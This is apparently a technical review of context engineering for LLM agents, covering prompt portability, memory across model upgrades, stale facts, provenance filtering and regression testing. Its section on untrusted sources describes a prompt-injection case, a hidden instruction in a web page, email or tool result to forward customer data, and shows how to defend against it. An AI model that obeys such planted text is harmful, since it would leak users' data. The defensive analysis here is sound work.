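Other tests of moving tuned prompts between models also gave mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B also helped Gemma-4-12B, while others did worse than the untuned starting prompt. But in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), ten prompts tuned on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters made the output of two much larger Qwen models more varied and novel.

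Length may explain some of the losses. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples to the minimum that one model needed, and the shortest ones left out information that other models required. Very long contexts can fail too. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, a playbook that ACE had built with DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's F1 on a legal test from 0.24 to 0.19. The method for choosing items may also need retesting, since Bala's packer beat a hand-tuned rule at one model size and lost to it at another.

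After an upgrade, the new model also works from notes the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested the effect by swapping the memory stores of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, while Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's. These changes average close to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss Qwen's loss. The likely cause is the quality of the notes, because in a preliminary check Qwen's kept 86% of the needed evidence and Llama's kept 65%. When both models filled in records with a fixed format, swapping the records changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, although the researchers had designed that format around the test.

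Changing the embedding model for only some stored passages can limit accuracy without causing an error. In the same study, re-embedding every stored passage with a newer model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while re-embedding only half raised it by 5.0 points, because vectors from the two models are not comparable. The search still ran, since both models produce vectors of the same length.

The earlier advice to retest standing instructions after a change of model therefore applies to tuned prompts and inherited memory too.

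### Outdated and contradictory entries

A store that keeps old facts can make answers worse even when the retriever finds the new ones. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. In one condition, the context had the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, they swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact. The prompt stated that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones.

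Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the context didn't include the outdated fact. Including it cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new errors repeated the outdated value. In a related test on 100 questions, raising the token budget from 64 to 512 cut Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the newest fact was in the context every time.

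The test probably overstates the effect of age alone. Many outdated values were true in the real world and their replacements were invented (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models' training favoured the old answer. Ordinary updates, such as a new router, don't have this bias.

*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflicts, found that models that detect an outdated entry do not always act on the new one. Models were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact, and struggled when one change made other memories invalid. For example, if a customer moves abroad, their delivery address, power adapter and warranty terms may all be out of date.

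Deleting old versions can also lose facts that are still true. Zhu and colleagues' simple retrieval system, which kept everything, gave outdated values for more than half of the changed facts with both GPT models in their main table. A memory that kept rewriting itself gave outdated values for only 4% to 19% of the changed facts, but it lost 88% to 97% of the facts that its tests looked for, including ones that never changed. It is safer to mark old versions as replaced, as Zep does, and have the program exclude them before packing unless the question is about the past.

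### Text from untrusted sources

Web pages, emails and tool results add text to the context that the developer did not write. Some of it may be an attack, such as a hidden instruction to forward a customer's data, but text written without malice can also mislead the agent. An old note with a colleague's former address can lead it to send a contract to the wrong person.

Relevance scores do not help here, because an attacker can write text that is highly relevant. The program therefore has to treat source and permission as a constraint on selection:

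$$\max_S f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(S) \le T, \quad S \subseteq A(u, a)$$

This is the earlier problem of choosing a set within a token budget, with the added constraint that every item must belong to $A(u, a)$, the set of items that user $u$ may see and whose source may influence action $a$. Subtracting a risk penalty instead would let in a sufficiently relevant item despite its source. *Context Engineering Is the New Prompt Engineering* (2026), an article for software developers, also recommends enforcing permissions when the program assembles the context.

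Which sources are allowed depends on the action. A forum post may help explain a blinking light, but it should not be used to set the size of a refund. When one model call has to explain the light and handle the refund, the program can take the refund amount from the order record and ignore any figure the model supplies.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models respect such rules when the untrusted text is already in the context. The audit used tasks that mixed authorised and unauthorised evidence, and changed only the stated source of a piece of text. Models gave less weight to text from an untrusted source, but did not ignore it. An explicit policy on which sources to trust reduced the errors without removing them, so an instruction to the model is not a substitute for filtering.

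The audit also found that testing one item at a time can understate the influence of unauthorised text. In one task, a customer asked for two bags on a flight, but the context also contained an old preference for four. The model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the current request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. Deleting only the old preference from the full context would probably have changed nothing, so a one-item test would have missed its influence. That influence appeared only when the better evidence was missing, which happens whenever a retriever misses a document.

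These are stress tests, and their error rates do not apply to working systems. The broader analysis of combined effects is also less reliable than the single example. Unauthorised items had excess influence in that analysis, but they had less influence than authorised items that played the same role.

### Records for replay and regression tests

None of these diagnoses is possible if the program keeps only the final answer. For each call, it should record:

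- the exact text sent to the model, the model's version and settings, and its output;
- every candidate item with its score, and the reason the program kept or dropped it, as ContextPipe's trace does for its own steps;
- the version of each memory entry at that moment, with its source, date and permissions;
- the results of tool calls;
- the versions of the prompt, embedding model and search index.

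With these records, a developer can rebuild the context of a failed call, change one thing and rerun the call. Replaying a whole agent run is harder because the recorded tool results are valid only until the agent takes a different action. After that, the program needs a simulated or live environment.

The original history is also worth keeping. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair a store of notes without it, they never regained 90% of the performance that the new model reached with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that threshold in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about \$0.76. Llama never reached it because it ran out of output tokens each time. These histories contain personal data, so the researchers recommend encrypting them, limiting access and scheduling their deletion.

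Each repaired failure can then become a regression test, which checks that later changes don't bring the fault back. Debois (2026), in *Context Is the New Code*, recommends treating context like software, with automatic tests before each release. Some of these tests need no model, because a program can check that the packed text contains the needed fact, that it has no entries that have since been replaced, and that every item is in the allowed set. These checks give the same result every time, so a single failure is enough to block a release.

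Tests that run the model are less predictable. Suppose a company has 100 such tests, and each passes 95% of the time when nothing is wrong. All 100 pass with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so requiring every test to pass would block almost every release. If the company reruns each failed test twice and raises an alarm only when all three runs fail, the chance of a false alarm across the 100 tests is about 1%. This rule still catches a fault that makes a test fail every time, but it has only a 12.5% chance of catching one that makes a test fail half the time. Tests for expensive mistakes, such as paying a refund twice, therefore need more runs and a stricter rule.
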